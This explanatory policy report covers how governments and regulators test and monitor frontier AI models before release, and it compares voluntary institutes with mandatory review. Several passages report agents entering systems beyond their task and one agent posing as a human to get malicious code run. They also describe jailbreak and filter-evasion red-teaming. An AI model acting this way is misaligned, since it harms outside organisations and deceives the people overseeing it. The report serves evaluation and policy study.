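# How governments and regional regulators could test and monitor advanced AI before deployment

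## What testing before deployment involves and who can do it

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer offers it to outside users. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards stop it from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Developers run evaluations themselves, and since late 2023 a few governments have also run them through small technical institutes, mostly with the developer's permission. People disagree about whether public bodies should be able to test models without that permission, and much of the disagreement is about when testers should get access and what they should have access to.

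### From the end of training to general release

Suppose a company has just finished training a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights, and has so far done little to make it refuse requests. At this stage, an outsider could test the unrestrained model and read the company's own measurements from training. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, raises the option of doing most testing on an early "proxy" that closely resembles the finished model. How closely the proxy must resemble it was still an open question.

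The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's staff use M to write code or run experiments. Much of the useful evidence at this stage is in the list of systems M can reach, the logs of what it did there and the reports of things that went wrong, none of which a test of M alone would reveal. A model can also harm people outside the company before it is released. In August 2026 The Indian Express reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) had exploited vulnerabilities in an internal test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

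The company then prepares M for sale by training it to refuse harmful requests and adding filters. AISI holds that an evaluator needs both this version and a "helpful only" version, which answers whatever the user asks. Without the second, a tester who gets no weapons advice from M cannot tell whether M is incapable of giving it or a filter blocked the answer, and the difference matters because users find ways round filters. AISI also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk to the engineers who know it best. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI, as NIST's AI testing centre was then called, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of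 them on unreleased models.

In a limited release, the developer gives the model to selected customers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes one such release, in which Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a group of partners who would use it to secure critical software. At this stage, an outsider can see what customers ask the model to do and whether it behaves as it did in the laboratory. However, hand-picked customers are a poor sample of the public, and an even poorer sample of the people a regulator worries about.

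After general release, anyone can test M, but only through the company's interface and with the safeguards on. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their weights. Outsiders can examine these models as thoroughly as they like, and nobody can take back the downloaded copies. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. Testing continues after release for both kinds of model. AISI advises testing again when the developer adds web search or other tools, and when outsiders find new ways to draw more capability from a model, which can happen without any change to M.

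### The kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, testers hide a string of text in a target computer system and see whether the model can break in and find it. Scoring is automatic, so the test is easy to repeat. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. A high score is fairly solid evidence of ability, provided that the testers did not tune the model on the same tasks. A low score is weaker evidence, because the testers may have failed to bring the ability out. AISI conceded in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim that it got as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker would.

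A human uplift study tests whether M helps a person do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do. In a hypothetical study, 100 volunteers without laboratory training attempt the same harmless procedure, which shares its difficult steps with making a pathogen. Half use M and half use an ordinary search engine. If 30 of the 50 with M succeed and 20 of the 50 with the search engine do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Such a study measures what a government cares about more directly than any quiz does, but it is slow, and its result is useful only if the harmless task is a fair stand-in for the dangerous one. The methods are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the US centre released a first draft of guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which the US federal government has adopted in place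 of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

Testers attack a model's safeguards to measure how hard it is to make the finished product misbehave. These testers, or "red team", might look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The department reports that the time AISI's red team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an increase of about 40 times. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The result is therefore best seen as a measure of the time and skill an attacker needs, and whether the safeguards are strong enough depends on who the attacker is.

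Tests of behaviour look at what a model does when it acts alone. Testers give it an ordinary task and some tools, then watch for steps nobody asked for. AISI found such a case in August 2026 while measuring something else in routine cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website. AISI stopped the test. A capability score would have shown only whether the agent completed its task.

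The last kind of test is a review of the developer's documents, which need not involve the model. A reviewer might read the company's claim that a filter blocks questions about nerve agents, ask for the test records, and discover that the company tested an older version of the filter. A review can also cover matters that no experiment on the model can, such as who inside the company may use it. But the reviewer depends on the company's own measurements unless somebody can repeat them. Six US companies took a step toward this kind of review when they agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

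Time limits how many of these tests anyone can run. AISI's 2024 plan has three tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, takes several more. Testing a model at all three tiers could therefore take well over a month. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners.

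### Six public functions

A public body can do six different jobs, so "the government should test AI" can mean several things. Before release, it can set the standard by defining in advance which test results would be too dangerous, run the tests, and decide whether the model goes on sale. After release, it can monitor the model's behaviour and harms, enforce the rules against a developer who breaks them, and withdraw the product.

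The US government's treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how separate these jobs can be. Amazon, a private company, found what the government called a jailbreak in Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, an export-control order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* recounts. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the commerce secretary said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. CAISI, the office with the technical staff, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that CAISI's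 evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

Executive Order 14409 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official then sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

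### Powers, from weakest to strongest

A public body's power over a developer can take five forms, which differ in what happens if the developer would rather not cooperate.

1. Under notification, the developer must tell the public body that M exists or is about to go on sale, and perhaps hand over some documents. The body learns something but tests nothing.
2. Under voluntary access, the body tests M if the developer agrees. AISI works this way, and others can disturb the arrangement: ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.
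3. Under compulsory access, the body can demand the model and the records, and penalise a refusal. M can go on sale in the meantime.
4. With a power to intervene, the body can order the developer to change, restrict or withdraw M, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act.
5. Under prior approval, M stays off the market until the body consents.

Intervention and prior approval both allow an authority to stop a model, but delay affects different people under each. If an authority with a power to intervene is slow or short of staff, the model stays on sale and the public bears the risk, whereas under prior approval the developer has to wait.

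These powers are ordered by strength, but a government can have a stronger one without the weaker ones. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to take two models out of use, even though its testing centre had no right to see any model. Under China's filing system, a public-facing service in practice needs the regulator's acceptance before it opens, although the word "filing" suggests that it only has to notify the regulator.

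### From Bletchley to the first institutes

The first government institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute that month; a British taskforce had been recruiting researchers since the summer. By February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's own chronology, it had begun testing models before release. The United States announced its institute at the same summit, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and placed it within NIST. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and did so before the release of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including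 France and Japan.

Both institutes were later renamed as the politics changed. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists would not decide what counts as bias and would study weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a move away from "safety". Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

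Neither institute can approve or ban a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI bills in Congress were still proposals at the start of December 2026. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British government has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards, but these are for discussion.

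The table shows the position as of 4 December 2026. The US column covers federal bodies only, and "none" means that no public body has the function specifically for frontier models.

| Function | US | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | CAISSI (voluntary guidelines); NSA (classified cyber threshold) | AISI (proposals only) | European Commission, under the AI Act | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with other state bodies |
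| Testing | CAISSI and security agencies, by agreement | AISI, by agreement | Commission's AI Office, with compulsory access | Provider's own security assessment, which the CAC reviews |
| Deciding on release | None | None | None | CAC, through filing, for public-facing services |
| Monitoring | CAISSI, by agreement | AISI, by agreement | AI Office | CAC |
| Enforcing | None | None | Commission | CAC, with other ministries |
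| Withdrawing | None; Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 | None | Commission | CAC |

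## The case for voluntary testing by a government institute

Supporters of voluntary testing think that a public institute learns more about a model when it has no power to stop the release. A company that shows a regulator an unfinished model also hands over evidence that could later delay the product, so its lawyers have a reason to share only what the law requires, and to share it late. If the institute cannot block anything, the company risks much less by sending an early version or admitting that a filter works badly. The institute can also replace a test that every new model passes with a harder one within weeks, whereas a regulator whose decisions bind companies would probably have to consult on the change and might have to defend it in court. Voluntary testing also need not delay a release, because the company still sets the date.

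Officials in Britain and the United States make parts of this argument. NIST lists information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements with developers, and says the agreements leave room to respond rapidly as AI advances. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and help the companies secure their systems. Some companies seem to want the arrangement too. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked US policymakers to give more money and support to the centre that tests its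 models, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Most of the case depends on the claim that companies are franker with a voluntary institute than with a regulator. This is hard to check because nobody has observed the same company dealing with both over the same model. The evidence is indirect. Companies have given the British and US institutes unreleased models and deeper access than any customer gets, although no British or US federal law required them to.

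### How AISI works

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill, and its access depends on separate arrangements with each company. One public arrangement is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed in December 2025. The company undertakes in it to deepen its work with AISI. The memorandum is not legally binding, as Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* points out, so AISI could not go to court if the company stopped cooperating.

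Besides security, the memorandum gives British scientists priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools, including its weather forecasting model, and provides for joint work on public services and education. The government therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it is testing, because it wants the company's help in other areas. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever softened a finding.

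AISI receives models before deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it what Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, calls "deep system access" for some of its work on safeguards. AISI asked for this sort of access in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists joint research with AISI on the social and emotional effects of AI systems and on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

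In return, the developer gets a list of things to fix. AISI employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make a model fail by feeding it carefully chosen inputs. Suppose they discover that a filter catches a dangerous request made in one message but misses it when the user spreads it over five. They show the company how they got past the filter, the company retrains it, and the specialists test it again. A regulator could do this too, but the company might be slower to reveal how its filter works if the regulator could use that information to block sales.

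Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment, which is some evidence that companies benefit from the testing. But the count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed, and an institute that relies on voluntary testing cannot force developers to fix them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes only part of what it learns. It puts out reports on trends across many models, and its study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science*. It also shares its evaluation software, which AI safety non-profits now use. But it does not give the public a full list of the models under test. When Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not name all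 the others, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. Some of this discretion is probably needed to get access, since a developer has less reason to share an unannounced model with an office that might announce it. As a result, outsiders have to take much of AISI's effect on trust.

### The US agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. The government was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

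On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover research and testing before and after deployment. The commerce secretary had designated CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, which helps companies that would otherwise get separate requests from defence, energy and intelligence officials.

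Several details of the arrangement support the claim that companies are more open with a body that cannot block them. Besides supplying unreleased models and models with weakened safeguards, developers have agreed to testing in classified environments. Some questions can only be tested properly there. If a model gives advice about a weapon, for example, the people and documents needed to judge whether it would work may be secret. A private evaluator without security clearance would have to guess or test an easier question.

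CAISI can draw on other agencies for some of these experts. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a cross-government group on AI and national security. NIST reports that evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This lets a small office borrow a chemist for a few weeks, for example. The arrangement depends on other agencies being willing to lend staff, and it means more people in government learn the details of an unreleased product.

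The agreements give CAISI little security. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing. The commerce secretary could therefore redirect or shrink it without asking Congress. Publication of its evaluations had stopped by August.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Such models help whoever gets them first, so the order tries to get them to the people who defend computer systems before attackers can use them, and its testing scheme follows from that aim.

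The process begins with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model performs advanced cyber tasks. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop one. The Commerce Department and NIST have a consulting role. The text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI had signed agreements with five developers a month before.

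The director of the NSA then decides how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not set a minimum score. A developer that thinks its model might qualify can ask the government while the model is still in development.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The access comes with conditions to protect trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

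The order's 30 days are counted back from the date a developer gives its model to organisations such as banks and electricity companies, not from public release, as many summaries say. If those organisations were due to receive the model on 1 October and the public on 15 November, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still be within the terms. A draft of the order had a window of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. AISI's full three-tier programme would not fit into 30 days, so a tester who first saw the model on 1 September might have to leave out the expert red-teaming. A developer could ease this problem by sharing an early version under its separate agreement with CAISI, but the order does not explain how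 the two arrangements would work together.

The scheme ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot cite the order to turn the 30-day window into prior approval. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later provision preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so companies cannot treat the disclaimer as a promise that the government will not interfere with releases. Ten days after the president signed the order, the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models.

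The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said a meeting with industry would take place the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. It also declined to say who had seen the document, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and seems not to have been published since.

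The government has a decent reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and an attacker might learn from them what to try. But it could publish the rest of the framework, including how long a review lasts, who handles the model and how a developer can dispute a designation, without revealing any test questions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of groups from left and right that wants the document published, and reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. It is odd to withhold the terms of a voluntary arrangement from some of the companies it depends on to join. A large company that has read the criteria can plan its next model around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess.

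### When a company declines

Neither the testing agreements nor the order penalises a developer that refuses testing, and the developer can release its model on schedule. The institute can test the public version afterwards, but with no more access than any other user. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

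In September 2026, Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1, then the newest version of its most capable line, with Britain's AISI. The company gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI did not get the model despite good relations and long experience of working with Anthropic, with which it said in the same letter it was in "daily conversation". The White House had reportedly asked US developers to hold new models back from British testers, so this was not purely the company's refusal, but AISI still had no legal means of changing the result.

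Partial refusal would be harder to notice. A company could send its model four days before release instead of four weeks, or leave the filters on, and still be publicly described as cooperative. An institute that complained might get even less access next time. A legal right of access would at least let its staff point to what they were entitled to.

Some developers were never part of the arrangement. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major US frontier developer now took part, counting Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not on that list, although it signed the White House accord in September. No Chinese developer has a publicly known agreement with either institute, and several release open-weight models. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well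 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if every US company cooperated fully, a model with much the same cyber skills as theirs could appear within a year without any US or British official having seen it first. Any national testing would have trouble with this, including compulsory access under US or British law, but a voluntary institute has the fewest other options.

### What a focus on cyber leaves out

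The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at breaking into computers but very good at helping a novice grow a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model, so the 30-day window would not apply to it. The wider US effort also covers biological and chemical weapons, which Tom's Hardware lists among the risks that CAISI evaluates. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed in partnership with the centre to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But running such a benchmark on a model before release depends on the separate agreements with developers, not on the order.

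Starting with cyber has some advantages. The tests are relatively easy to score, the NSA has people who understand the subject, and defenders can act on the results. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the manufacturer can fix it before the model's general release. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. A month's warning that a model gives good advice on pathogens would be less useful, because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software. The useful response in biology would be to strengthen the model's safeguards or withhold the model, and the order provides no way to require either.

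A more serious omission is behaviour. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system when told to, but in the incidents of summer 2026, agents entered systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Two models could get the same score and be treated alike under the threshold even if only one of them was inclined to stay within its instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods look only at the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester would have to read every step the agent took to find a serious mistake made along the way, and there is no standard process for doing this.

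Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the voluntary institutes could answer that other agencies already deal with discrimination and fraud, and that a testing centre with a few dozen tasks should choose the ones where government has secret knowledge. This division of labour is fair only if the other agencies can also access the models, and the agreements do not give them access.

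### Access has widened without compulsion

The best reply to these objections is that the number of agreements has grown. The US centre had agreements with two developers in August 2024 and with five in May 2026. In Britain, AISI added the Google DeepMind memorandum in December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. Even the trouble over British access eased within weeks. In October, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, and this happened without Parliament passing a law. If companies saw the tests only as a burden, one would expect the number of agreements to have fallen.

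How much this proves depends on why the companies agreed. The May agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review, too soon for the reports to have caused them. But officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order during the spring, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. A company that expected a mandatory scheme had good reason to join a voluntary one first, hoping to show that the law was unnecessary. If that is what happened, access widened partly because companies thought review might become mandatory, and it might narrow again once that seems less likely.

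Companies may also worry about what else the government can do to them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court over it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. On this view, the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. A statute that set out what officials may ask for and how they may respond to a refusal would constrain the government as well as the developer.

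The administration has meanwhile encouraged an alternative to its own testers. The accord of September 2026 commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a turn toward self-policing and apparently away from the June order. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies also hire their own evaluators. The voluntary institutes would still have a role, because a private auditor cannot easily bring in classified knowledge or compare the unreleased models of five competitors. But a developer that is not required to use either could choose the less demanding one.

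Narayan was cautious about the access he had secured, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had spent weeks in talks with the US government and the developers to get that access back, and nothing in the arrangement prevents the country from losing access to the next model.

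## The case for mandatory government review before release

Under mandatory review, a developer must give a public body its model before selling it, whether or not the two are on good terms. A British law of this kind could have made access to Mythos 5.1 a condition of selling it in Britain, so AISI would not have had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill. Some proposals would let the body only give advice after testing the model, while the strictest would require its approval before release. Bullock writes in a commentary for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that senior US officials were considering a mandatory scheme like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) around the time the White House issued its voluntary order in June 2026.

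### Why a company might release too early

Most product law lets a company sell a product without prior approval and holds it liable if the product causes harm. If a kettle burns people, the maker recalls it and compensates them, and the prospect of paying leads companies to make safer kettles. This approach fails when nobody can undo the harm. Recalling a model would not stop a new virus that it had helped someone spread, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that liability cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

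A developer also keeps most of the profit from its model but bears only part of the harm it might cause. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving frontier models, lists this among the main reasons to regulate them. People hurt by a cyberattack on a hospital may never have used the model that helped carry it out, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer one.

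Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, but only one spends 30 days on outside tests. The other has a month to sign up customers, and many of them will have built their software around its model by the time the tested model goes on sale. A company that would test for 30 days if its rival did the same may therefore skip the tests. A law that binds both companies removes the disadvantage of testing, which no voluntary institute can do. However, it does not affect a rival in a country without such a law, unless that rival also wants to sell where the law applies.

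Some company leaders describe the same pressure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he said Anthropic was carrying out one part of his plan alone, but the rest needed coordination across the industry and with governments. This is some evidence that companies feel unable to slow down by themselves. But the head of a leading company may also have a commercial reason to favor rules that smaller rivals would find expensive.

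### When review is worth the delay

A simple test compares the harm that a review prevents with the cost of waiting for it. Review pays if:

chance of disaster × chance that review catches and fixes the problem × size of the harm > cost of delay

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a review would catch and fix the fault half the time. The expected gain from the review is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million. If each day of delay costs the company and its customers $10 million, a 30-day review costs $300 million and is worth having. If reviewers would catch the fault only 20 per cent of the time, the expected gain falls to $200 million, which is less than the review costs. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 30 per cent.

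On the same figures, the company might not wait unless the law required it to. If it would go bankrupt after paying out $20 billion, its expected loss from a disaster is $200 million, and a review that halves the risk saves it only $100 million. If most of the cost of delay falls on the company, it will release M at once, even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited. The argument is weaker for the richest developers. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, so on paper it could pay for the whole disaster. In practice, it would pay only if a court held it responsible for what somebody else did with its model.

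In countries that already have a voluntary institute, the cost-benefit test should count only what a mandatory review adds. If voluntary tests would catch the fault 30 per cent of the time and a mandatory review 50 per cent, the law adds 20 percentage points, worth $200 million. That is less than the full $300 million cost of delay. But if the voluntary tests already took 15 of the 30 days, the extra delay costs $150 million and the law is worth having.

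Reviewers will also hold back some safe models. If they delay one safe model in ten by another 30 days, the average cost of review rises by about $30 million. Many models will also be less dangerous than M. For a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, a review that catches half the faults is worth only $50 million, so an otherwise good scheme can become wasteful if its threshold covers many harmless models.

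Supporters could reply that $100 billion is far too low for the harms they fear. If the harm is $1 trillion, the gain is $2 billion even at the 20 per cent catch rate. Much of the disagreement comes from this calculation, because nobody has a well-founded figure for the chance of disaster, and a guess multiplied by a trillion dollars can justify almost any delay. The catch rate is easier to estimate, because a government could plant known faults in test models and count how many its reviewers find.

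### A full approval scheme and its author's doubts

Salvador's version of prior approval can cover developing a model as well as selling it. The regulator decides based on experiments that demonstrate safety. The design is modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

Before training a model, M, with more computing power than a set threshold, a company must get permission. To do so, it describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its safety and security measures. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists the requirements M must meet before it can go on sale, and the company plans a set of experiments for each one. The experiments take place after training, and the results are checked against the list. If M meets every requirement, it receives a deployment card setting out the conditions for legal use, along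 with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

Under an approval scheme, the company has less to gain by withholding test records, because it has to show that M meets each requirement and a missing record delays its own sale. *Certified Safe* recommends considering an approval step in any regime, partly because it promotes transparency. Supporters of voluntary testing object that companies hide things from a body that can block them. This objection still applies to problems nobody knows to ask about. If the company has noticed an odd behaviour in M that no requirement covers, it still has a reason not to mention it.

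Salvador acknowledged several difficulties. The regulator would need a complete and specific list of requirements that together show a model is ready, and reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. A computing threshold might be a poor way to filter out safe models. Companies could break the rules by using a model internally without permission, and the process might burden American developers. In 2024, Salvador supported prior approval but mostly argued for the preparation it would need. The urgent recommendations were to improve evaluation techniques, begin specifying what counts as ready, and better track the computing power that companies use.

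Two years later the preparation was incomplete. Khan finds that there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up AI development), or even to test for cyber and biological risks. A regulator that had to approve M in 2026 could therefore say a good deal about whether M can break into a computer, but much less about whether it would do so unasked. The workload might be manageable, though. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, although new versions of their models could multiply the reviews.

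### What the bills and company plans would require

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had welcomed the June executive order as a step in the right direction but said that, because it was voluntary, it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations under the bill, and developers would have to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do this before first release and again after any substantial modification.

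The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended once by another 30. It would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill covers the biological risks that the executive order left out. The bill doesn't seem to cover some agents' tendency to enter systems without being asked, unless the regulations count this as a cyber capability. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

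The extension matters because the three tiers of testing in AISI's plan could take well over a month. On the invented figures, a 60-day delay would cost $600 million, more than the $500 million the review is worth, which would be a reason to extend only if the first 30 days turned up something suspicious. If the evidence by then suggested a 3 per cent chance of disaster, finishing the review would be worth $1.5 billion.

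The rule on missed deadlines protects developers from an agency that is slow or wants to stall, but it makes the public somewhat less safe. Suppose the NSA finished only half its reviews on time and an unfinished review caught nothing. The catch rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent and the gain would fall to $250 million, while developers would still have waited 30 days. The law would then fail the test even though each completed review was as good as before. The bill's value therefore depends heavily on whether the agency has enough staff. Gottheimer argues that private testers could not do the reviews instead, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

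OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day the president signed the executive order, calls for a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to do it. In the terms set out earlier, CAISI would have compulsory access without a power to intervene, because it could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

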